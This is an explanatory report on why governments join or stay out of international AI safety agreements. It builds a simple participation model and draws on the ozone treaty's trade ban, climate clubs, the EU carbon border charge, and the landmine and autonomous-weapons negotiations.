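# Diplomatic cost and participation incentives in international AI governance agreements

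## Why governments join international agreements or stay outside them

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) set out what governments will require of the companies that build AI systems and what governments will tell one another about the risks. Each government decides whether to join by weighing what the agreement offers, what burdens it imposes, and what happens to countries that stay out.

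On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France held a meeting in Paris, partly by video, on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the US Treasury Secretary and the leaders of eight foreign governments among the participants. Nine governments signed the resulting declaration, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, and so did the American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Although its Treasury Secretary took part, the United States did not sign, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), and neither did China. Whatever the US government's reasons, the declaration contains no penalty for governments that decline to sign.

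### Consent, signature and ratification

No treaty binds a state that has not agreed to it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for treaties between states, describes free consent as a universally recognised principle. It calls a state a "party" if the state has consented to a treaty and the treaty is in force for it. Any other state is a "third State", or more plainly, an outsider. States that have joined a treaty form a coalition if they can act together towards outsiders.

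Endorsing a declaration is the lightest commitment a government can make. The UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that diplomats often choose the title "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations and not creating legal duties, as they did with the Rio Declaration of 1992. A declaration is still binding if the governments meant to bind themselves, as Britain and China did in their 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, which is a treaty. Occasionally, parts of a non-binding declaration become binding later. Provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, for example, became binding as customary law, the body of rules that grows out of states' long practice.

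Signing a treaty goes further, but usually does not bind a state to its terms. Under the United Nations convention, a signature alone is binding only if the treaty says so or the negotiators clearly intended it. Otherwise, the signatory must only avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, and even that duty ends once it makes clear that it will not become a party. To be bound, it must later ratify the treaty, in many countries after a vote in parliament. A state that took no part in the negotiations can usually join later by acceding, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Once the treaty is in force, a state that has ratified or acceded must carry it out in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for not doing so.

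Governments can also leave an agreement, so they go on weighing membership long after they ratify it. World Coalition's *Glossary of the Second Optional Protocol*, written for campaigners against the death penalty, defines withdrawal as a state's act of ending its obligations under a treaty. In one of the arms control cases described in *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, without withdrawing, and said it would keep to the numerical limits.

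### Free-riding and what outsiders lose

Much of the benefit of an AI safety agreement reaches countries that never join it. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe the dangers of advanced AI as global externalities, harms that fall on people far from whoever made the decision. Their examples include models that help invent dangerous chemicals or write malware. Such models affect a state even when foreign companies build them and the state regulates its own industry well.

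If twenty governments make their companies test models for these abilities before release, the lower risk also protects a twenty-first government that requires no testing. That government is free-riding, because it benefits from the others' restraint without accepting any itself. Its companies may even win business from competitors that bear the cost of testing. Opponents of AI regulation were already citing national competitiveness in 2023, and Ho and colleagues thought this pressure might strengthen as the technology advanced. If enough governments choose to free-ride, the group of twenty never forms.

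Free-riding has a price, however, and three different groups can charge it.

Other governments impose the diplomatic cost of staying outside an agreement, which is a loss of reputation, influence over the rules, or goodwill on other matters. A country outside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for instance, cannot sit on the 35-member board that decides whether to report a suspected violator to the UN Security Council.

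The domestic cost comes from a government's own voters, legislators, companies or experts. Three American companies signed in Paris, but their government did not. The administration would incur a domestic cost if the companies or their allies in Congress held that against it.

Material cost means trade, technology, money or security that others deny to a government that stays outside an agreement. In June 2026 a US order barred all non-Americans from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to suspend them for every customer (Chan, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). The order showed foreign governments what a supplier could withhold, although it did not punish anyone for staying outside an agreement. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, took it as a reason to "build out and diversify".

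Material cost is the easiest of the three to write into a treaty and the easiest for an outsider to foresee. A common method is issue linkage, which ties membership of one agreement to gains or losses in another field, such as trade. But a coalition that refuses to sell to an outsider loses the sale, so its members must be willing to accept a small loss themselves. Diplomatic cost doesn't require such an arrangement, but it is much harder to observe because governments seldom announce that they have withheld a favour.

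### The participation condition

A simple inequality, the participation condition, puts these considerations together. A state joins when

G − C + X(m) ≥ 0.

G is the extra safety a state gains from its own joining. C is its compliance cost, or what it gives up by obeying the rules. For the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest models, that includes a technological lead. X(m) combines the benefits that only members receive with the penalties that only outsiders suffer. It grows with m, the coalition's share of the markets and suppliers the state depends on, because losing access to countries that buy 60% of a state's exports does far more harm than losing access to countries that buy 5%.

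G does not include S, the safety a state gets from other states' restraint. A state that joins receives S + G − C plus the member benefits, and a state that stays out receives S minus the penalties. S cancels out of the difference between these payoffs because the state gets it either way. This is the free-rider problem, and it explains why a government can sincerely believe that an agreement makes the world safer and still decline to join.

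Diplomatic costs belong in X because displeasing forty governments is worse than displeasing four. Domestic costs fit less neatly because voters may punish a government for staying out no matter how small the coalition is. The simplest way to include them is to add a fixed amount to X.

In an invented example with arbitrary units, a state with no great lead in AI to lose has G = 1, C = 4 and X = 10m, where m is the coalition's share of the markets and suppliers the state needs. With no coalition, m is zero and joining leaves the state 3 units worse off. The state joins once 1 − 4 + 10m ≥ 0, which happens when m reaches 0.3, or 30% of those markets and suppliers. If staying out also carried a fixed domestic cost of 1, the threshold would fall to 0.2.

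Now suppose that ten such states exist, and that each of them supplies a tenth of the market on which all ten depend.

| States already in | m | G − C + 10m | The next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | stays out |
| 1 | 0.1 | −2 | stays out |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1 | stays out |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | joins |
| 4 | 0.4 | +1 | joins |
| 9 | 0.9 | +6 | joins |

The first three states lose by joining. The fourth breaks even and joins, which makes joining more attractive to the fifth, and so on until all ten are in. Three members is therefore the tipping point, the smallest coalition that gives the remaining states a reason to join. The coalition can also unravel. In a coalition of four, each member has three partners and is just willing to stay. If one leaves, the remaining three have only two partners each, are one unit worse off inside than outside, and have a reason to leave too.

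Real states differ, so they will not join in as orderly a cascade as the table shows. The table also compares only joining an existing coalition with staying outside it. A state that joins as the tenth member mainly to escape a penalty may well have preferred no agreement at all.

X gives the first members almost no reason to join, so they need another one. Some have a low C because their own laws already require what the agreement requires. Others want to help draft the text, or have voters who care about the subject. Middle powers are states such as Canada or Norway that have economic or diplomatic weight but no company at the front of AI development. They often have little to give up under rules aimed at frontier AI, but their joining also restrains few dangerous models. A coalition can therefore gain members quickly without making anyone much safer.

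Negotiators can spare the first members this loss by postponing a treaty's obligations until a set number of states has ratified it. Under the United Nations convention, they can decide how and when the treaty enters into force. In the invented example, a clause requiring four ratifications would mean that no state has to comply until the coalition is large enough to hold together. Until then, states that have ratified must only refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose, and even that duty ends if entry into force is unduly delayed. However, the clause gives states no reason to ratify quickly, so a treaty can wait years for its fourth ratification.

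### Paying members or weakening the text

Penalties are one way to get a state to join an agreement. A coalition that cannot or will not use them has two others.

An agreement can attract members by offering them benefits. According to Wasil and colleagues, the IAEA helps member states with peaceful nuclear energy, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the same for peaceful chemistry. They suggest that an AI agreement could provide for sharing safe applications of the technology. Ho and colleagues suggest, in what they label a speculative idea, that a joint international effort to develop frontier AI or distribute access to it might draw states into a system of rules. In the example, a benefit worth 2 to each member lowers the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1, so only one state has to join at a loss.

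The states with the best AI have the most access to offer other members, but the financial cost of sharing it is a smaller problem than the security risk. General-purpose AI has both civilian and harmful uses, as Ho and colleagues warn, so a coalition that rewards its members with powerful models may spread the abilities it was formed to contain. Access also gives a country little reason to join if it already builds such models at home.

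The other way is to ask less of members. Negotiators can replace a duty with a recommendation, drop inspections or exclude the difficult systems, all of which reduce C. These changes usually reduce G as well, because a member that restrains itself less produces less safety. If a weaker text halves both numbers in the example, to G = 0.5 and C = 2, the threshold falls to 0.15 and the agreement attracts members more easily, but each member contributes half as much safety.

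The Biological Weapons Convention shows how weak a lenient agreement can be. It bans the weapons but has no formal inspection process and relies on what states choose to report. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the convention until defectors exposed the programme. The United States rejected a proposed verification method because it feared exposing proprietary information. An AI agreement that let inspectors examine models and data centres would provoke the same objection from companies with far more valuable secrets, and their governments would count the exposure as part of C.

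### Breadth against strictness

Stricter rules make wide membership harder to achieve because compliance burdens some states more than others. Each tightening of the text raises C, and the states with the most to give up leave first. In an agreement on frontier AI, these are likely to be the states whose restraint matters most. Doubling both numbers in the example, to G = 2 and C = 8, raises the threshold to 0.6. Six of the ten states would then have to join at a loss before the seventh joined willingly, compared with three under the original text.

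Voting rules can sharpen the conflict. Under the United Nations convention on the law of treaties, all the states drafting a treaty must by default consent to its text, although an international conference can adopt one by a two-thirds vote. When decisions require consensus, any state can block them, so the least willing participant sets the level of ambition. This can continue after the agreement takes effect. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, works by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that critics accuse Russia of using that rule to block updates to the control lists.

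Reservations and optional protocols raise the number of members in a treaty by letting some of them promise less. A state may attach a reservation when it joins, which excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. Negotiators may also add an optional protocol, a separate instrument that binds only the parties willing to accept more obligations, creating what the UN Treaty Collection calls a "two-tier system".

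A strict agreement can still attract wide membership. The chemical weapons treaty that the OPCW administers has 193 members and allows inspectors into any of them. A state with no chemical weapons gives up little by joining and receives help with its civilian industry, so most states benefit from membership. Frontier AI is a harder case because the models that a strict agreement would restrain also earn money and provide military advantage. When a state would give up a lot by joining, and neither payment nor weaker terms would persuade it, the remaining option is to make staying outside less attractive, as the ozone treaty did by banning trade with non-members.

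## The ozone treaty and its trade ban on non-members

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. When these chemicals escape, they rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, noted in 1997 that the damage is the same wherever CFCs escape. Each government could therefore hope to benefit from other countries' cuts without making its own.

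The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty that overcame that temptation. Twenty-four countries agreed to it in 1987 and every member of the United Nations later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. The original text required industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption within about a decade. Amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out, which developed countries completed by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

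### What outsiders could no longer trade

Article 4 of the treaty sets out the penalties for staying outside it. The 1987 text gave members a year from the treaty's entry into force to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members (UN Environment Programme, *Article 4*). The amended text, also on UNEP's site, sets the date at 1 January 1990 and extends the ban to chemicals that members added later.

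The ban then extended to goods containing the chemicals. Members had three years to draw up a list of these goods, after which they had to stop importing them from non-members. The 1991 list included refrigerators, car air conditioners and portable fire extinguishers, so the ban also threatened exporters who had never made CFCs. Article 4 also required members to consider banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvent. Customs officers would have struggled to identify such goods, and in 1993 the members decided that a ban was not feasible.

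The treaty also limited exports to outsiders. The 1987 text barred developing-country members from selling them controlled chemicals from 1993. Industrial members could go on selling, but each sale would count against their own allowance. The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 a member could no longer subtract what it sold to outsiders, according to the text in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 of them to an outsider would therefore have consumed 100 tonnes under the treaty, although only 80 stayed at home. In 1990, before that rule took effect, the members amended the treaty to ban all exports of these chemicals to outsiders from 1993. Members also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to outsiders and refrain from new subsidies for such exports, except where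 the equipment reduced emissions.

A country outside the treaty could keep selling to members if it submitted data showing that it fully complied with the controls and a meeting of the members confirmed this. A government that accepted the cuts but objected to membership could therefore avoid the import bans. This exception made the bans easier to defend as protection for the ozone layer.

The treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. It took effect on 1 January 1989 with about thirty members. The consumption requirement mattered more than the number of states, because it ensured that members would make up most of the world market when the bans began. According to the OECD, 163 countries had ratified the treaty by 1997. The last UN member ratified it in 2009.

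### Delay and money for developing countries

The preamble to the *Montreal Protocol* acknowledges that developing countries need "special provision". Under Article 5, those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person per year could delay the cuts by ten years. They could join at once, avoid the trade bans and keep using CFCs during the delay.

The delay was not enough for China and India. Both used few CFCs per person but expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators. Their governments argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for the remedy, and they asked for money and access to the technology for making substitutes.

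In London in June 1990, the members agreed to set up a fund that would pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. It started with $160 million for three years, and members promised a further $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. The grace period postponed the cost of compliance and the fund then paid much of it, which helped meet the participation condition, the test of whether joining leaves a state better off.

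### Why the United States led

Although the United States was the largest producer of CFCs, its government had reason to support the treaty because it had calculated that the benefits would far exceed the cost. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the cost to the country at about $21 billion and the benefit at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from skin cancer deaths avoided over the following century and more. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the agency still expected a benefit of about $1.4 trillion. Such estimates depend heavily on the value assigned to a life saved decades later, but even a tenth of the lower figure would have covered the cost several times over. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* also attributes the treaty's success partly to the fact that, for influential states, the benefits justified acting alone.

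American companies also faced regulation at home. The government had banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, and the Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate further if it expected harm to the ozone layer. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the agency in 1984 for failing to do so, and the settlement gave the EPA until late 1987 to decide whether to regulate further. Producers could therefore expect American rules with or without a treaty, but a treaty would also bind their European and Japanese competitors.

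The industry's lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, endorsed international limits in September 1986. DuPont, the world's largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It had been researching substitutes and could sell them to the same customers.

### Barrett's tipping point

*Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (Inside Climate News, 2021) reports that the economist Scott Barrett believes climate negotiators should learn from the treaty. He argues that the trade ban changed each government's decision. Without the ban, a country did best by staying out whatever others did. The ban made joining the better choice once the coalition was large, though staying out was still better while it was small.

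Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out a version of the model that Barrett published in 2016. Each of N identical countries can spend an amount Y on cutting emissions or keep the money. Every unit spent brings each country a benefit b, which is less than 1, so no country recovers its own spending. A ban on trade between members and outsiders costs a country g for each trading partner on the other side of the divide. If z other countries are already members, the payoffs are:

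- joining: bY(z + 1) − g(N − z − 1)
- staying out: bYz + Y − gz

Joining is at least as good when

z ≥ (N − 1)/2 + (1 − b)Y/(2g).

For 21 countries with Y = 10, b = 0.2 and g = 1, the tipping point is 10 + 4 = 14, so a country joins once 14 others have. If the lost trade is worth only a quarter as much, the tipping point rises to 26. There are only 20 other countries, so the ban never works.

In this model, the trade ban hurts members as well as outsiders, so the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries. The first few countries to join would cut themselves off from most of the world economy. The Montreal Protocol's entry-into-force clause protected early joiners from this.

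The ratio of the cost of complying with the treaty (Y) to the loss from being barred from trade with its members (g) matters as much as the size of the coalition. The Montreal bans covered a narrow range of goods, so g was small for most countries. That loss could still be large enough to make joining worthwhile if substitutes for the controlled chemicals were cheap, because Y would then be small too.

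Barrett's other condition is that the threat be credible, which requires that the countries making it would be better off carrying it out than backing down. Trade bans often fail this test because they also hurt the country imposing them. The ozone treaty's ban passed because of leakage, the movement of production to countries without controls. If members had kept buying from non-members, CFC factories could have relocated and sold back into the same markets. Members would have lost the industry while still suffering much of the damage, so enforcing the ban was in their own interest.

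Barrett was less hopeful about using this method against climate change. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy, and proposed splitting the problem into separate, linked agreements. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, which he later co-wrote, recommends agreements for individual industries, with access to trade as the incentive.

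Even a credible ban does not guarantee a large coalition. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find that linking trade to a shared benefit produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each government's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. In the 21-country example, full participation and no participation are both stable outcomes.

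### Nordhaus's climate club

William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, worked out how large a trade penalty would have to be to hold a climate agreement together. Each member of his club sets a minimum domestic price on carbon dioxide and charges a tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff rate is the same for every product, from steel to fruit, because its purpose is to make governments join.

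His model divides the world into 15 regions. He combined four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%. For each of the 44 combinations he looked for a stable coalition, one in which no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving together.

In one example, the United States is deciding whether to join a club of rich countries with a carbon price of $25. Without tariffs, joining would cost it $11.6 billion a year in extra emissions cuts and save it $3.4 billion in climate damage, a net loss of $8.2 billion. With a 4% tariff on non-members, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off, because it would avoid losing $15.6 billion from other countries' tariffs and gain $36.7 billion from charging tariffs itself.

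| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $12.50 or $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $50 | 2% | about 3, unstable |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | about 4, unstable |
| $100 | 10% | fewer than 15 |

At a carbon price of $100, the club largely fails. A country such as the United States or China might suffer about a tenth of the world's climate damage, so on its own it would set a carbon price about a tenth of the efficient one. Joining a $25 club would raise its price from $2.50 to $25, while joining a $100 club would raise it from $10 to $100. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply over that range, but the tariff costs an outsider the same in both cases. Most governments therefore prefer to pay the tariff, and because few join, few countries charge it.

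Carbon-intensive economies join least often. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff above zero, Canada joins in 88%, the United States in 70%, China in 63% and South Africa in 45%. Nordhaus also ran the model on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, starting with the countries that had accepted binding targets and with no penalty for leaving, and the coalition collapsed every time.

The results assume that no country retaliates. This matters a lot because more than two-thirds of the trade advantage in the American example comes from taxing other countries' goods. Nordhaus proposed amending international trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but the amendment would need the consent of the countries facing the tariffs. He offered the model as an extended example and warned of the danger to the trading system.

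### The EU's carbon border charge

No government has adopted Nordhaus's tariff, but since 1 January 2026 the European Union (EU) has charged importers for the emissions from making certain goods. This charge, the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers pay roughly the carbon price a European producer would, less any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. A foreign government that taxes the emissions itself therefore collects money that would otherwise go to the EU.

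The charge gives countries less incentive to participate than a club tariff does. Nordhaus calls this kind of measure a carbon duty and expected it to do little to increase participation, because it applies only to the emissions from producing exported goods. For example, the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a duty would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) describes the charge as a tool both to prevent leakage and to promote decarbonisation worldwide.

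Some of the EU's neighbours and trading partners have copied its mechanism. The Global Climate Policy Project's *Putting Climate Coalitions into Practice* (2026), from a group at Harvard and MIT, records that Serbia introduced an import tax on carbon-intensive goods in January 2026 and that Norway adopted the EU's mechanism in June. Britain plans its own for January 2027, and Taiwan is aiming for the same year. Australia, Thailand and Turkey are considering one. The project attributes much of this interest to governments' worries that their own industries face foreign competitors that pay no carbon price.

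It is harder to tell whether the charge has led countries to tax their own emissions. In *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), the World Bank counted 87 carbon pricing policies in May, seven more than a year earlier. India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam have introduced new ones, according to Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* (2026). The European Commission argues in *How EU climate diplomacy is driving carbon pricing around the world* that the charge encourages partners to develop such systems. The timing fits this claim, since governments had known about the charge for years and could have acted in anticipation. But carbon markets also take years to design, and the World Bank recommends them for the revenue and efficiency they bring, so these countries may have had other reasons to adopt them.

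India has responded to the EU's carbon border charge by introducing carbon pricing, though Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) notes that India and South Africa have repeatedly condemned the EU for acting unilaterally. India's trade agreement with the EU entitles it to any relief from the charge that the EU gives another non-member country, and the two sides have discussed European funding for cleaner steel and aluminium production in India, as the Global Climate Policy Project reports. The dispute has continued despite this, and in November 2026 Euronews published *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India*.

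The EU has also struggled to keep the charge strict. After farmers complained about the price of fertiliser, the Commission eased the rules for that industry. It has also proposed giving European factories free emission permits until 2038 instead of 2034, which would slow the charge's phase-in. On 1 December 2026, negotiators agreed to add 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium from 2028, but also to allow temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). An exporter who expects more exemptions has less reason to press its government for a carbon price.

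### How much the trade ban achieved

Every country eventually joined the ozone treaty, so there are no permanent non-members to compare with members. A trade ban that works perfectly also leaves little direct evidence, because every country joins before the ban hurts its trade. The best evidence of the ban's effect is the order in which countries joined and what each stood to lose.

The trade ban does little to explain why the first members joined. When the United States ratified in 1988, there was no coalition that could exclude it, and the EPA's figures and the prospect of domestic regulation were sufficient reason to ratify.

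China and India's decisions to join are evidence that the fund attracted members. Both stayed out after the ban was written into the treaty in 1987, then joined within two years of the members' 1990 offer of money. The ban may also have influenced them, since restrictions on refrigerators and other goods were due to begin in 1993. But both countries had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves, so exclusion would have hurt them less than it hurt a small importer.

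The ban probably mattered more to South Korea, which sold cars and refrigerators to treaty members and joined in early 1992. Small countries that imported all their CFCs would lose most of their suppliers if they stayed out, but would get money and ten extra years to comply if they joined.

All of this was easier because substitutes for CFCs existed. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists them alongside scientific consensus and a danger the public could easily understand. *Earth stewardship* credits the threat to trade with part of the success. The two explanations are linked in Barrett's inequality, because a cheap substitute lowers Y, and when Y is lower, a narrow trade ban can be enough to persuade a country to join. If CFCs had been as hard to replace as coal, the same ban would probably have failed. Substitutes and American self-interest seem to have done most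 to start the treaty, and the fund seems to have done most to bring in the largest developing countries. The ban discouraged the remaining countries from becoming havens for CFC producers.

### How AI compares

AI resembles the ozone case in several ways. The harm crosses borders, a few large companies make the product, and strict rules in one country could push business to another. Losing business this way would give members their own reason to restrict trade with outsiders, which is what made the Montreal ban credible. Customs officers can also stop shipments of advanced chips, much as they could stop shipments of refrigerators. Several draft AI treaties include a similar trade ban for these reasons.

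A grace period might also work well in an AI agreement. Most developing countries have no company near the frontier of AI development, so exempting them from costly rules for some years would add little danger, provided that frontier companies could not move there to escape the rules.

But frontier AI has no equivalent of the CFC substitute. DuPont could give up one chemical and sell another to the same customers. A company that agrees not to build a more capable model has nothing comparable to sell instead, and its government may also lose a military advantage. The $240 million that helped bring in China and India would be trivial compared with either loss. The benefits of an AI agreement are also harder to establish. The EPA could estimate skin cancer deaths from measurements of ozone and ultraviolet light, but experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so a government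 that dislikes an agreement can more easily dismiss the estimates.

Detection is a further problem. Inspectors could find CFCs in a refrigerator, but the members gave up on restricting goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. Most AI products resemble those goods, because a report or a piece of software reveals little about the model that helped to produce it. Customers can also use a model over the internet without anything passing through customs.

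The ozone coalition also included the largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals from the start. A coalition of middle powers that banned AI trade with the United States and China would cut off its own supply.

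## Landmines and autonomous weapons: bans sought without the main military powers

An antipersonnel landmine explodes when a person steps on it or touches a wire. Soldiers who lay mines seldom clear them, and in the early 1990s mines left over from wars in Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan were still killing and maiming civilians. In 1997 most of the world's governments agreed to ban the weapon. Unlike the ozone agreement, their treaty has no trade ban on countries that stay out, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. Its supporters relied instead on stigma, the shame attached to a weapon and to anyone who uses it.

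Campaigners and a group of governments now want a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention. The same three military powers would have the most to give up under such a treaty.

### How Canada took the landmine ban out of Geneva

Governments first tried to deal with mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Each of its protocols covers one kind of weapon, and members choose which protocols to accept. Decisions require consensus, so every member has a veto. In May 1996, after long talks, the members agreed to tighten the protocol on mines. The new text required mines to be detectable and restricted those that stay live indefinitely, but it still allowed armies to use mines.

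About fifty governments that wanted more met in Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return by December 1997 to sign a complete ban. He had not cleared the deadline with other governments. Austria wrote the draft, and the final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997. Only governments that had endorsed a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban could take full part, and the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so opponents could attend but could not weaken the text.

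In Oslo, the United States asked for changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula and a delay of several years before the ban applied in full. The other delegations rejected them, and President Clinton announced that the country would not sign. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, which took effect in March 1999.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, or help anyone else to do so. The ban on helping came closest to putting the United States at a material disadvantage, because an American commander could not ask Canadian or British troops to help lay a minefield. Otherwise, countries outside the treaty faced only criticism.

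### What stigma changed

Stigma can hurt a government that uses mines, both diplomatically and at home. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, tried to apply both kinds of pressure. It has published a yearly report naming the states that make, sell or use mines. In the United States, campaigners wrote to 47 companies that they had linked to mine production, and 17 of them, including Motorola, agreed to stop supplying parts.

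The United States never joined the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, but its policy moved a long way towards it. Congress halted exports in 1992. Bill Clinton said in 1998 that the country would join by 2006 if the armed forces could find alternatives to mines. George W. Bush dropped that aim in 2004 but promised to give up mines that stay live indefinitely. In 2014 Barack Obama confined use to the Korean peninsula. American forces last laid antipersonnel mines in large numbers in the Gulf War of 1991, and later fought for years in Afghanistan and Iraq almost entirely without them.

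China, India and Israel, which also stayed outside the treaty, announced halts on exports of antipersonnel mines, and open trade in the mines largely ended. More than fifty countries once produced them, and about a dozen still do or reserve the right to.

It is less clear how much of this the treaty caused. The United States halted exports five years before the treaty, so the campaign gets the credit for that. Antipersonnel mines also sell for a few dollars each, so exporters lost little by giving up the trade. Stigma seems to have worked best where mines were of little use and the government answered to voters. Myanmar's army has kept laying mines throughout the treaty's existence, and Russia has laid them across large parts of Ukraine since 2022.

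Even in the United States, restraint on antipersonnel mines depended on who was president and whether there was a war. Donald Trump lifted Barack Obama's limits in 2020, and Joe Biden restored them in 2022. In November 2024, Biden approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which had joined the treaty and so promised never to acquire them.

### The withdrawals of 2025

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland, which shares a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, announced two weeks later that it also intended to leave, and its parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. The treaty requires six months' notice, and all five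 countries had left by late February 2026.

Ukraine also moved to leave in mid-2025. Under the treaty, a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war, so Ukraine declared that it was suspending its obligations, a step the treaty does not provide for.

These governments had changed their minds about how much they gave up by complying. A country loses little by giving up mines while it expects peace, and Finland and Poland had both joined the treaty as recently as 2012. After Russia invaded Ukraine, their planners thought they might have to slow an army that itself used mines freely. The treaty did not require Russia to give up mines in return, because Russia had not joined it.

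Leaving also carried little political risk. The four ministers acted together and so shared the blame, and their most powerful ally, the United States, was outside the treaty and had just shipped mines to Ukraine. The Finnish vote suggests that staying would have been harder to defend at home. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision and warned that such departures weaken the stigma against mines everywhere. Some 160 states remain in the treaty, but most of them do not expect a neighbour to invade.

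### A decade of talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW's members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and the consensus rule that had frustrated Canada soon held up the talks. By 2018 a majority of participating states wanted a legally binding instrument, but the only recommendation that every state could accept was to keep exploring "options", as Stop Killer Robots (2018), the main campaign coalition, complained. The convention's 2021 review conference also ended without a mandate to negotiate. Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed the lack of progress on the absence of a common purpose, the consensus rule, the lack of deadlines and threats to the participation of outside groups, and concluded that the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty.

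The members then gave a group of government experts until 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". That wording let the experts draft provisions without deciding whether anyone would negotiate them.

The group finished early on 5 September 2026. Its report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists what was removed after objections from states including Russia and the United States: coverage of the design and development of weapons, references to ethics, and any mention that a system should be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The report also covers only international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war, whereas earlier drafts covered all international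 law. Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution over objections. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, but they record every government's position. The table shows the votes in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, where every UN member has a seat.

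| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Russia, the United States and three others |

The 2023 figures come from the United Nations, the 2024 figures from Human Rights Watch (2024), and the 2025 figures from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly later adopted the 2024 resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

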